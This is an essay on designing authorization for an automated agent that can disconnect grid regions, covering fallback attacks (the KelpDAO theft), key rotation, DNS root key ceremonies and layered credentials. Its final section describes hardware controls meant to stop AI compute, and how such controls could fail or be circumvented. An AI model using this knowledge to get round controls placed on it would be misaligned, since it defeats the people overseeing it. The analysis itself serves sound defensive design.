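An operator might have the gate require signed approvals normally but accept a telephone call from the ministry when the signing service is down. An attacker who can imitate the minister but can't forge a signature then has a reason to knock out the signing service first. The backup would be sensible if only accidents such as storms took the service down.

Let s be the chance that the attacker can forge an order on the strong channel, w the chance that he can do so on the weak one, and b the chance that he can block the strong one. If these are independent, his chance of getting a false order through is

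s + (1 − s) × b × w.

Suppose s is 0.1%, w is 10% and b is 80%. The attacker's chance of fooling the gate is 0.1% without the fallback and 8.1% with it, which is close to the 10% he would have if the gate used only the telephone. If the signing service is down for natural reasons 1% of the time, the operator accepts this added risk to rescue at most 1% of genuine orders.

Thieves used this method in April 2026 to take about $292 million in cryptocurrency from KelpDAO. The project's system for moving assets between blockchains relied on a company called LayerZero. One blockchain can't read another directly, so LayerZero ran a verifier that watched the first blockchain and signed a statement confirming each transfer. The second blockchain released the money based on that statement.

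LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) confirms that the attack depended on a forced fallback. The verifier got its data about the first blockchain from several servers, some run by LayerZero and others by outside companies. The attackers altered two of LayerZero's servers so that they gave false answers to the verifier and true ones to the company's monitoring tools. Because the verifier also consulted the outside servers, the attackers flooded those with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier then switched to the altered servers and signed for a transfer that had never happened.

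The two altered servers ran in separate regions with no direct connection. But in its fuller report in May, LayerZero (2026) traced the break-in to one developer whom the attackers had tricked and who had access to both. Separating the servers reduced the risk that one hardware fault would affect both, but did not protect them from a stolen login.

A second verifier might have stopped the theft. KelpDAO had once required two verifiers to agree but later reduced the number to one. LayerZero's first statement stressed that it had advised against this. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reported that, three weeks after the theft, the company conceded it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. LayerZero now refuses to be the only verifier for any application. Its account of who was to blame deserves some suspicion. Its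 account of the fallback is more credible because it exposes a weakness in the company's own system, and two outside security firms took part in the investigation.

The number of sources that must agree should stay the same when some of them stop responding. If LayerZero's verifier had required a response from an outside server before signing, the flood of traffic would have delayed transfers instead of allowing the theft. An operator who still wants a weaker backup can limit the actions that backup can authorize. For example, a phone order might be enough to cancel a disconnection that has not started, or to disconnect one line for a few minutes, but not to black out a region.

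Some fallbacks are harmless. In CIBA, an agent that normally waits for a notification may also ask the provider directly, so a lost notification doesn't matter. The agent has to prove its identity to the provider either way, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the notification.

### When separate channels share a supplier

Operators can also lose redundancy by simplifying their systems. Workers KV, the storage system whose failure caused Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, had lost its earlier redundancy by then. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that from 2018 the system kept every item with two outside providers and could answer requests when one failed.

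Early in 2025 the company dropped one of its two storage providers. The two copies of the data disagreed too often, and the providers' different limits, interfaces and ways of failing made them a lot of work to run together. Managers knew that dropping one increased the risk but saw it as a temporary step while the company built its own storage. The remaining provider failed before that storage was finished.

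The Cloudflare services that failed that day look like separate products, so customers would have found it hard to see that they could fail together. An operator who sent one channel through Cloudflare and another through a company that depended on it would have counted two channels but lost both in the same outage.

Cloudflare also could not switch the old provider back on, because the equipment for running two providers was gone and the code had decayed from lack of use. It also had doubts about the old provider, which had often returned errors. So the engineers built a second store from databases that Cloudflare runs itself and copied the data into it. The system now sends every write to both stores and reads from both at once, so a fault in either shows up in normal use. The grid's operator could get the same benefit by sending routine messages over the fibre, radio and satellite links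 every day, since a satellite terminal left unused for months may not work when it is needed.

Cloudflare plans to eventually stop using outside storage. That would prevent the kind of failure it had in June, but all the copies would then depend on one company's software and staff. A bad update could reach every copy, as Google's faulty policy entry did.

Keeping two stores also makes revocation harder. Workers KV reports a write as successful once one store confirms it, then repairs the other in the background, usually within seconds. Copies cached around the world can stay out of date for up to 60 seconds. Cloudflare accepts these delays in exchange for speed and availability. But an old copy could cause a check to accept a permission that was just withdrawn, so the grid's offices would need confirmation from both stores and every gate.

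Deleting a withdrawn permission is also unsafe. If the deletion reaches only one store, the repair process treats the item as missing there and copies it back from the other. Cloudflare therefore replaces a deleted item with a marker that has a newer timestamp, and removes it fully only after both stores have the marker. An authority should likewise record a revocation as a new signed entry and keep that entry until the original permission has expired.

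## How are key holders and keys replaced without handing control to an attacker?

The gate also needs signed entries that change the offices' keys, because judges retire, ministries merge and officials lose their signing devices. Suppose any three of the five offices must approve a disconnection, but one administrator at the grid company can edit the gate's list of public keys. He could replace all five keys with ones he controls and sign the order with three of them. An attacker would then need to compromise only the administrator, even though the policy still required three signatures.

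### The power to change the list

Anybody who can install software on the gate, or restore a lost key from a backup, has similar power. If a people must approve an action, c people can change the list of offices or the threshold, u people can update the gate's software and r people can recover a key, then

number of people an attacker must capture = the smallest of a, c, u and r.

In February 2025, drand's developers found a flaw that reduced c to one, because a single rogue member could have changed the group and its threshold.

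A false change to the list does more lasting harm than a false order, so setting c to three, the same as a, is risky. Three captured offices that can only order disconnections might black out one region. If they can also change the list, they can expel the two honest offices, which could then no longer cancel anything. Setting c to four makes this harder, but if two offices lost their devices, the other three could still order disconnections and could never replace the missing two. A reasonable compromise is to let four offices change the list immediately and three do so after a waiting period in which the others can object.

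Each new list of key holders should include a number and the hash of the previous list. Enough of the offices on the previous list should sign it. A substation that loses contact for a month can then check each change in order when it reconnects. Until then it trusts the old list, so an attacker who has collected the keys of three retired officials can still give it orders. Outgoing officials should therefore destroy their keys in front of a witness, and the list should have an expiry date, like any other stored permission.

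### Refreshing shares

If the offices hold shares of one key, they can replace the shares without changing anything at the gate. In the earlier toy example, the secret 7 lay on the line 7 + 3x modulo 17, and the three holders had shares 10, 13 and 16. To refresh them, each holder picks a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 6x, 10x or 5x, and sends every other holder the line's value at that holder's number. Each holder then adds the values of all three lines at their own number to their old share. The three lines add up to 21x, or 4x modulo 17, so the new shares are 14, 4 and 11, which lie on 7 + 7x. The secret is still 7, so the public key stays the same.

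Suppose a thief copied holder 1's old share and later steals holder 3's new one. He computes 10 × 10 + 8 × 11 = 188, which is 1 modulo 17, not the secret, 7. The holders publish their slopes multiplied by B, as in key generation, so everyone can check that nobody has changed the secret.

Suppose a thief has an independent 2% chance of copying each office's share in any month. If the offices don't refresh their shares, he has about a 7% chance of collecting at least three of the five over a year. If they refresh every month, he must copy at least three in the same month, and his chance over the year falls to about 0.09%. Refreshing gives this protection only if the offices remove his malware and delete their old shares each time.

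An office that is offline during a refresh misses its new share, and its old share no longer combines with the other offices' new ones. Three offices could refresh without the other two, but the next order would then need all three. Those three can later compute a new share for each missing office without revealing their own.

An interruption halfway through replacing the shares is more dangerous, because it can leave some offices with only new shares and others with only old ones. Under a three-of-five rule, the key can still be used because at least three offices will always hold shares from the same generation. Under a four-of-five rule, the key would be lost if three offices had only new shares and two had only old ones. The offices should keep their old shares until enough of them have confirmed that the new ones work.

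### Passing the key to a new committee

The holders can also give the key to different people without rebuilding it. Each old holder treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the newcomers. Suppose holder 2 has died. Holder 1 hides its share in the line 10 + 3x, and holder 3 hides its share in 16 + 2x. New member j receives the value of both lines at j and combines them with the weights that holders 1 and 3 would use for signing:

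10 × (10 + 3j) + 8 × (16 + 2j) = 7 + 12j (modulo 17).

Four new members would get the shares 2, 14, 9 and 4, and any two of them could sign. If the old holders had used parabolas instead of lines, signing would take three members.

A handover needs at least t of the old holders, so waiting too long can make it impossible. If each of the five offices has a 5% chance per year of permanently losing its share, and nobody replaces the lost shares, there is an 8% chance that at least three are gone after five years. Replacing lost shares every year cuts this to about 0.6%.

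But neither a refresh nor a handover changes the private key, so three retired officials who kept shares from the same generation can still sign. A new government that distrusts its predecessors would need a new key. Separate signatures are better here, because removing one office's key from the list makes every gate that receives the update reject that key's signatures.

### Recovery and objection

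If more than n − t holders lose their shares, the key can only be recovered from a backup. The operator can encrypt a copy of the key and split the decryption key among people who don't normally sign. This gives an attacker another way to get the key, so the recovery threshold should usually be higher than the signing threshold. A higher threshold is also practical because recovery can wait a few days for people to travel, while the response to an overload can't.

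A waiting period protects against capture by giving honest officials time to notice a malicious change. The gate announces a proposed change to the list of key holders and holds it for perhaps 14 days. One objection during that time should raise the number of signatures needed from three to four. It should not cancel the change, because a captured office could then block its own removal forever.

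An attacker who has cut the line can also block objections, so the gate should count only the days on which it has received a signed message from the offices confirming that nobody has objected. A long storm would then delay replacements but would not let a false one through.

### Who holds the office

If the judge's successor inherits her signing device and PIN, the gate needs no update. But the old judge may have kept a copy of the key, and anyone who seizes the building may get the device. If each official has a personal key instead, somebody must certify that the key's owner holds the office until a stated date. Whoever certifies an official can choose who fills that seat, so if the minister certifies all five officials, c is one again. Instead, the judges' council could certify the judge, and the speaker of parliament could certify the parliamentary officer.

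An election has a known date, so the old certificate can end when the new one begins. This is harder if the loser disputes the result. Keeping the old certificate valid until a successor arrives lets the incumbent gain by delaying, but letting it lapse leaves no one with a valid certificate for the office. The rules could let the outgoing official approve only protective actions, such as reconnecting a region, for a fixed number of weeks.

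A corrupt official has to be dismissed quickly, but a minister might also dismiss the regulator for refusing to sign. Letting any two other offices suspend a key immediately helps, while a replacement still has to go through the waiting period. The threshold must stay at three signatures even while keys are suspended. If the gate required only a majority of the active offices, an attacker who held two could suspend the other three and approve anything.

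If two people claim to be the regulator, each with a document from a different body, the gate can check which claim satisfies rules that the offices signed before the dispute began, though it can't settle constitutional law. If both claims do, or neither does, the gate should freeze the seat until a named court signs a ruling, which means whoever controls the court would control the outcome. The other four offices can carry on, but with the earlier figures a three-of-four rule blocks 1.4% of genuine orders instead of 0.12%. If three seats are in dispute, no order can pass, which would stop a usurper from blacking out a city but would also block a real emergency order.

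### The key that signs the internet's root

The Domain Name System, or DNS, turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists who runs .org, .com and every other ending. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check signatures on DNS records by starting from one public key, which each resolver stores. Anyone with the matching private key could forge the starting point for every resolver's checks.

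ICANN, a non-profit, coordinates internet names. Its affiliate PTI runs the IANA services and holds the private root key, which it uses only to sign a second key. The company Verisign signs the root zone with that second key. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 US proposal, would have split the root key among several operators, each holding a share. Today, one operator keeps the whole key inside tamper-resistant hardware, and outsiders hold the means to unlock it. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who must be present when the key is used.

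| Role | What the person controls | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the safe room, together with a witness | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator | 1 |
| Safe security controllers, in two pairs | The safes | 1 from each pair |
| Crypto officers | Cards that activate the key | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holders | Shares of the key that decrypts the backups | 5 of 7, only to restore a backup |

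Signing therefore takes at least seven people. The crypto officers and recovery share holders must come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, and nobody may hold two roles. PTI assumes that 5% of these people are dishonest and calculates that the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million.

The crypto officers alone don't bring the risk close to that figure, because the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is 0.38%. Also requiring a dishonest controller from each pair lowers it to about 1 in 28,000, and the administrator and the witness account for the rest of the reduction. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that people are dishonest independently of one another. If one employer could direct everyone except the crypto officers, who are outsiders, the chance would be 0.38% again.

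Recovery is harder to subvert than signing but easier to block. With the same 5% chance for each holder, the chance that five of seven share holders would collude is only 0.0006%. But if each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable, absences would block a recovery 0.38% of the time and a signing only 0.0006% of the time. This tradeoff is sensible because PTI needs signatures several times a year and may never need the backups.

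### Two ceremonies in 2020

Each PTI signing ceremony normally produces signatures covering about three months. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that the ceremony due on 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California, was postponed because staff doing routine maintenance had found a fault in a safe the day before. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, explained that they could not open the safe and might move the ceremony to a complete replica of the site in Culpeper, Virginia. Workers started on the safe that Friday. By Saturday evening UTC they had opened it and were fitting a new lock, according to Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, and the ceremony was rescheduled to start just over three days late. Having seven crypto officers did not help with the broken lock, but the delay did no damage because PTI had a second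 site and signatures already in hand.

The pandemic was a more serious test because it kept many key holders away at once. In late March, Davies (2020) reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some had withdrawn because of government or company restrictions or a lack of flights, and that IANA was not highly confident of meeting its normal quorums. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, signature checks would start to fail in July.

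Four crypto officers sent their safe deposit keys to ICANN, and staff stood in for them at the ceremony on 23 April 2020 (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). According to The Register (2020), ICANN had considered drilling the boxes open. It also planned to produce signatures covering nine months instead of three, enough for the root zone until the end of March 2021.

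Each crypto officer's card stays in a locked box in PTI's safe room, and the officer takes home only the metal key to that box. PTI, as the operator, could drill into the boxes to get the cards, but that would leave damaged boxes and torn tamper-evident bags for auditors to find. The three-of-seven rule therefore does more to expose misuse by the operator than to prevent it. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* similarly argues that the ceremony is valuable because it turns hidden administrative power into steps that others can challenge.

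Like stored permissions, signatures made in advance improve availability but increase exposure. If someone had stolen Verisign's working key in the summer of 2020, signatures made in April would already have certified it for months ahead. Under the current rules, each signature is valid for at most 21 days. After a disaster, PTI may make extra signatures further ahead if both operators' executives agree, but it must keep them in secure storage until they are due.

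The Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, has the power to relax these rules. It decides for itself which amendments are important enough to announce beforehand, and in an emergency its changes take effect on publication. The outsiders whose cards limit the operator have no automatic right to vote on the committee. Public scrutiny restrains it, as does the fact that no administrator can edit the list of trusted keys inside the world's resolvers.

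### Changing the root key

DNS resolvers that update automatically accept a new root key only if the old key has signed it and it has appeared in the signed key list for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that an attacker with a false key would therefore have to keep control for over a month. Under the standard, RFC 5011, the 30-day count also restarts if a resolver receives a properly signed list without the new key, so the real operator can restart the count by continuing to publish the real list.

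In *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), ICANN explains that it postponed its first key change, due in October 2017, for a year because of confusing signals from the root servers, and then found that most resolver operators were well prepared. The next change took another eight years, partly because ICANN had to hold ceremonies remotely during the pandemic and then needed a new key for new hardware.

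IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable. IANA published the new key on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that update automatically should have begun to trust it on 10 February. The switch to the new key was due on 11 October 2026, which left 20 months to update any resolvers that still did not trust it. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key by July 2026.

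The change happened on the planned day. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives the time as 14:00 UTC. It adds that ICANN announced completion four days later, with reports of some affected systems still under review. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption. One administrator reported that servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer find signed domains, so email had piled up, and an owner of an ASUS router said its software had only the old key. These systems wrongly refused valid domains because they had missed the updated list of trusted keys. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

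An emergency would allow far less time. If PTI discovers at a ceremony that it has lost the key, Verisign still has signatures for at least 33 days. PTI allows itself 48 hours to produce a new key and must give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it, leaving one day to spare. Nobody can use the lost key to sign its successor, so the automatic method fails and each resolver needs a manual or software update.

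A thief who steals the key can also use the automatic method, because he can sign a successor of his own. PTI commits to publishing an interim key within 48 hours, but expects that key to support an orderly automatic change only "in favorable circumstances". IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan v3.7* (2025) lists equipment theft under both compromise and loss, because the operator may be unable to sign without the stolen hardware.

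The grid's operator could prepare for theft or loss of the current key by generating the next key in advance, storing it at another site under different holders, and putting the hash of its public half in every gate. A gate would accept only a successor that matches the hash. A thief with the current key could still sign false orders until the offices replaced it, but could not install his own key. The offices could replace the current key even if they had lost it, as long as enough holders of the next key could reach it.

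## How can the designs be combined, and what does each one cost?

Operators usually combine these designs. At the DNS root, outsiders unlock the main key only a few times a year to sign the working key that Verisign uses every day. This keeps the people who can grant authority off the network, while a machine that is always online does the frequent work. The grid's operator could arrange the five offices the same way.

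### An authority that grants and a server that confirms

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of this arrangement, which lets computers on a network know which key belongs to which user. As on the web, an authority signs a certificate linking a key to its user. Anybody can store and pass on the certificate, so the authority can stay offline. But an authority that rarely signs has to issue long-lasting certificates, so a stolen key stays usable for longer.

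Their solution adds an online agent, which they call O. The authority signs a weaker certificate, under which a key counts as the user's only while O vouches for that same key. O countersigns for short periods and keeps renewing. The receiver needs both signatures, so

end of the permission = the earlier of the certificate's expiry and the countersignature's expiry.

O cuts a user off by no longer countersigning. O can't grant access by itself, because the authority signs a separate certificate for each key and O can only confirm those. An attacker therefore has to capture the authority to gain new access, but can defeat a revocation by capturing O and countersigning until the authority's certificate for that key expires.

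The system that Lampson and colleagues built used a variant in which a receiver believed a certificate only if it arrived over an authenticated channel from the server that stores the certificates. This saves O the work of signing, but a gate that has to keep working through an outage is better off with a signed countersignature that it can store. They also concede that nobody can revoke O's own authority quickly, because the chain of authorities has to end somewhere.

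Many AI agents already use a simpler form of this. An authorization server issues access tokens, and South notes that the agent has to refresh them if they expire before a task is finished. If one server both grants and renews permissions, an attacker who captures it can create new permissions as well as prolong old ones.

### The grid with two layers of permission

Suppose that at 06:00 and 18:00 every day, three of the five offices sign a grant that lasts 24 hours. It lets the agent disconnect any one region for up to two hours while the gate's own meters show an overload. Every 30 minutes, an online service issues a credential under the grant. The credential lasts two hours or until the grant expires, whichever is sooner.

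The gate runs beside the agent on separate hardware and stores both the grant and the credential. When the agent asks to disconnect a region, the gate checks the offices' signatures on the grant, the service's signature on the credential, both expiry times, the agent's signature on the request, and the meters. The grant names the agent's public key because, if the service could choose the key, anyone who captured the service could enrol their own software as the grid agent. Lampson's authority signs a certificate for each key for the same reason.

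**A one-hour outage.** The line between the gate and the service fails at 18:42 and comes back at 19:42. The gate holds a credential issued at 18:30 and valid until 20:30, so the agent can keep acting throughout the outage. Even if the line had failed just before a renewal, the credential would have had 90 minutes left.

If the storm cuts the gate off from the service for three days, the agent loses its permission within two hours and can't disconnect a region for the remaining 70. A 24-hour credential stored directly at the gate would have lasted at least 12 hours, so the two layers make long outages worse. If the service can still reach the gate but not the offices, it can keep issuing credentials for 12 to 24 hours, depending on when the offices last signed.

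The offices could add a reserve credential that lasts four days and allows one 30-minute disconnection of one region, again only during an overload. If they renewed it along with the grant, it would still be valid after any break shorter than 84 hours. A revoked reserve credential could stay usable for four days, but an attacker could use it only to black out one region for half an hour.

An attacker who controls the online service can stop issuing credentials, which has the same effect as an outage. He can also ignore a revocation and keep issuing credentials until the grant expires, which takes at most 24 hours. But he can't widen the permission or use it without the agent's key. To misuse a withdrawn permission, he needs control of the service and the agent, plus a real or faked overload. Once the offices discover the break-in, they can name a different service in the next grant and send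 the gate a signed revocation of the old one.

Two captured offices can't sign a grant, but they can refuse to sign one, and then all three honest offices have to take part. If each honest office is unreachable 5% of the time, an attempt fails 14.3% of the time. A failed attempt would usually block an emergency order with a fifteen-minute window. It would usually only delay a grant, because the operator has 12 hours to find the missing official before the old grant runs out.

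Letting any two offices cancel a grant, as they can a disconnection, would be dangerous because a captured pair could cancel every grant as soon as the others signed it. The operator could instead let two offices suspend a grant for two hours, once a day, and require three to revoke it. A captured pair could still stop the agent for two hours a day, presumably during the evening of the storm.

**A revocation during a partition.** At 18:43, a minute after the line to the gate fails, three offices revoke the grant. The service receives the revocation and stops issuing credentials, but the gate accepts its stored credential for another 1 hour 47 minutes, until 20:30. If the break is between the offices and the service instead, the service keeps issuing credentials until the grant signed at 18:00 expires, 23 hours 17 minutes after the revocation. The short credential limits exposure only if the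 revocation reaches the service. The offices could avoid most of this delay by also sending the signed revocation straight to the gate by radio or satellite.

After a wrongful blackout, investigators would have a grant signed by three offices, the service's credential and the agent's signed request. They would also want the gate's log of what it allowed. Chepuri and Srivastava include a hash of the previous record in each log record, so editing an old record breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the gate could rebuild the whole chain, so the gate should regularly send the latest hash to the offices.

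The main burden is on the officials, who would probably stop reading a document they signed twice a day all winter. A weekly grant would give them less to read, but a captured service could then keep a revoked permission in effect for up to a week.

### Making the online service harder to capture

COCA, short for Cornell OnLine Certification Authority, was an early attempt to spread a service like this over several machines. Zhou, Schneider and van Renesse (2002) explain that an authority kept offline is safe from network attacks but can't confirm or withdraw certificates on demand. They kept theirs online and designed it to survive the capture of some of its servers. They suggest COCA could serve as the online half of a design that keeps another authority offline, the same role the service has in the grid.

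COCA has 3t + 1 servers and tolerates t captured ones, so the smallest version has four servers and tolerates one. It combines three of the mechanisms already described:

- The servers hold shares of one signing key, and any t + 1 of them can sign. With four servers, an attacker who has captured one needs a second.
- The servers store certificates by quorum, and 2t + 1 of them process each request. Any two such groups share at least one honest server, so a query always reaches a server that knows the latest completed change.
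- The servers periodically refresh their shares.

An honest server won't help sign a request that no client made, because every message between servers must include the client's signed request and the signed messages from earlier steps.

Suppose the grid's service is unreachable 5% of the time and an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling it. With four servers that each have these same odds independently, the service's downtime falls to 1.4% and the chance that an attacker can sign for it falls to 0.23%. But if all four servers run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend different hardware and operating systems at each site, though their own four internet sites all ran Linux.

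They measured COCA on four servers in one building, and then on four at universities in Norway, California, New York and New Hampshire.

| Operation | One building | Four distant sites |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a query | 0.63 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Replace a certificate | 1.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Refresh the key shares | 2.0 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

When the servers were in one building, they spent most of each query or replacement computing signatures, which modern processors do much faster. When they were at distant sites, about 88% of the time went to waiting, mostly for each other's messages, and faster processors would shorten that wait only a little. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a gate that renews its credential every half hour.

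Zhou and colleagues also attacked the system in one building. When all clients shared one queue, a hostile client that sent more than 10 requests a second shut out an honest client completely. When each client had its own queue, the honest client's requests took about twice as long as usual, however many requests the hostile client sent, up to the tested maximum of 100 a second. At that rate, checking signatures began to overload the servers. The grid's gate should have its own queue, because otherwise an attacker could stop the agent by flooding the service for two hours.

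COCA has weaknesses that would matter to the grid. Its protection depends on an attacker not capturing two servers between refreshes, and an attacker who slows the network also slows the refresh, which gives him more time to capture the second server. The design calls for each server to reload clean software during a refresh to remove malware, but the prototype didn't do this.

COCA replaces a certificate by creating the new one before cancelling the old, so both are briefly valid. The opposite order would have left a moment with no valid certificate, and making queries wait for the replacement to finish would have let attackers block them. COCA's order favours availability, but a grid service might prefer the reverse when the change is a revocation. The timings from distant sites come from 100 runs over three days, so they measure speed but give little evidence of how reliable COCA would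 be over a winter.

### Chips that stop without regular signatures

Similar layers appear in proposals to control the hardware that AI runs on. These proposals usually start from a fear that AI development could become too dangerous to continue at full speed. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, looks for a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He says he would support this only if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough.

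In Buterin's example, every industrial-scale AI machine contains a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature from each of three international bodies every week. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties. The signatures would not name individual machines, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. Buterin argues that this would make it hard to exempt favoured users such as armies, and that the nuisance of getting weekly signatures would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

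Because the signatures are the same for everyone, a data centre could copy them from any public source, and an attacker would struggle to block them all. The weak point is the rule that all three must sign. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, through a technical fault or an internal dispute. The chance that at least one week in a year goes unsigned is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ = 79%,

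since three bodies sign 52 times each. A rule requiring two of the three would cut this to about 1.5%. But then the military-linked bodies could outvote the civilian one, and no single body could stop the machines when it saw a danger that the others ignored. A better fix might be for each signature to last two weeks, so that one missed week does no harm, at the cost of a stop that takes up to two weeks to work.

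Buterin calls his proposal a temporary stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Updating the rules by quorum

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more adaptable control. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could prove claims about how the owner uses the chip, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking a very large training run unless several states have approved it.

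Either the owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules. In an international version, some key states or a large majority of the participants would have to sign each change. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months. A new rule could therefore take up to three months to reach a chip whose owner avoids updating. Petrie and colleagues say that governments could shorten the interval in a crisis, but that change would itself require an update, so a chip on a three-month interval might not get it in time.

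Mandatory updates also give power to anyone who can block them. If the states can't agree on the next update, every chip eventually stops, so a state with a veto could threaten a shutdown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same work, considers extending an update's life when the approvers disagree, and a baseline set of rules that would act as both a fallback and a "Bill of Rights". With a fallback, a deadlock would limit the chips to the baseline instead of switching them off.

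Other proposals leave the choice to a smaller group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical alliance of chip-producing states that could require several parties to sign before a frontier training run begins, and could switch off a batch of chips that smugglers had diverted. The power to switch off specific batches would deter smuggling more than a rule that treats all chips alike, but it would also let the alliance switch off a country's chips in a dispute unrelated to smuggling.

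### Who could misuse the stop

A quorum makes a shutdown system harder to capture but doesn't remove the danger. Three international bodies might depend on the same few governments for money and staff, and anyone who captured those governments would then control all three signatures. Under Buterin's rule, an attacker needs all three bodies to keep the machines running but only one to stop them, so a government that controlled one could extract concessions by threatening not to sign. Because the design is all-or-nothing, carrying out that threat would do much more harm to a government that uses AI itself than to one that doesn't.

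Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". They would reduce it by requiring several major states to approve every rule, and they note that a system which only verified claims would give states no coercive power they lack today. That defence doesn't cover the version that enforces rules, under which a state outside the approving group couldn't veto the rules imposed on its data centres. They also expect that states convinced of the danger would impose some oversight anyway, and that their system would be more open and better at protecting privacy than the alternatives. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

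In their design, a separate mechanism wipes the chip's secrets and can permanently destroy the chip if somebody breaks into the enclosure. Nobody can trigger this mechanism remotely, so a captured quorum could block chips with a malicious update but could not use it to destroy them.

These controls are still proposals, although Petrie and colleagues point out that some AI chips already have hardware encryption and can prove some of their security settings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but becomes a single point of failure, since everything passes through it. The rival design spreads small security blocks through the chip and keeps the public keys used to check licences in memory that is fixed at the factory. This stops an attacker from replacing the keys, but it could also stop the regulator from replacing them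 if the matching private keys are stolen, unless the chip leaves the factory with spares.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that on-chip controls will probably have irreparable flaws that let owners get around them, unless governments make a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of insecure chips. A hardware security expert interviewed for the paper said it is very difficult to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. The paper prefers separate hardware that only does verification, which is close to the case for keeping the grid's gate apart from the agent. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expect that reaching a very high standard of security will take several years.

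### The costs side by side

The table uses the grid's numbers. In the first two designs, a live order has a fifteen-minute window and needs approval from three of the five offices. The stored credential lasts 24 hours, and the offices renew it every 12. The last row shows the two-layer design without the reserve credential.

| Design | Outage it survives | What an attacker must capture | Longest exposure after a revocation | Delay when the agent needs to act | Record of who approved |
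|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature | Two missing offices, but not a cut line to the gate | Three key shares from the same generation | 15 minutes | The time officials take to read, plus seconds to sign jointly | None in the signature, so the offices need a separate log |
| Quorum of separate signatures | Two missing offices, but not a cut line to the gate | Three offices, or something they share, such as a supplier | 15 minutes | The time officials take to read | Every office's own signature |
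| Stored credential | Any break shorter than 12 hours | The agent, for anything the credential allows | 24 hours | Almost none | Who signed the credential, but nobody approves each action |
| Redundant channels | Loss of all routes but one | Any one channel if orders are unsigned, or the signing keys if they are signed | Unchanged if every route fails, otherwise the time the revocation takes to arrive | The time a message takes on the fastest working route | None beyond what the message contains |
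| Two-layer grid design | 90 minutes between the gate and the service, or 12 hours between the service and the offices | Three offices for a new grant, or the service and the agent to keep using a revoked one | 2 hours if the revocation reaches an honest service, otherwise 24 hours | Almost none | The offices' signatures on the grant and the agent's on each request |
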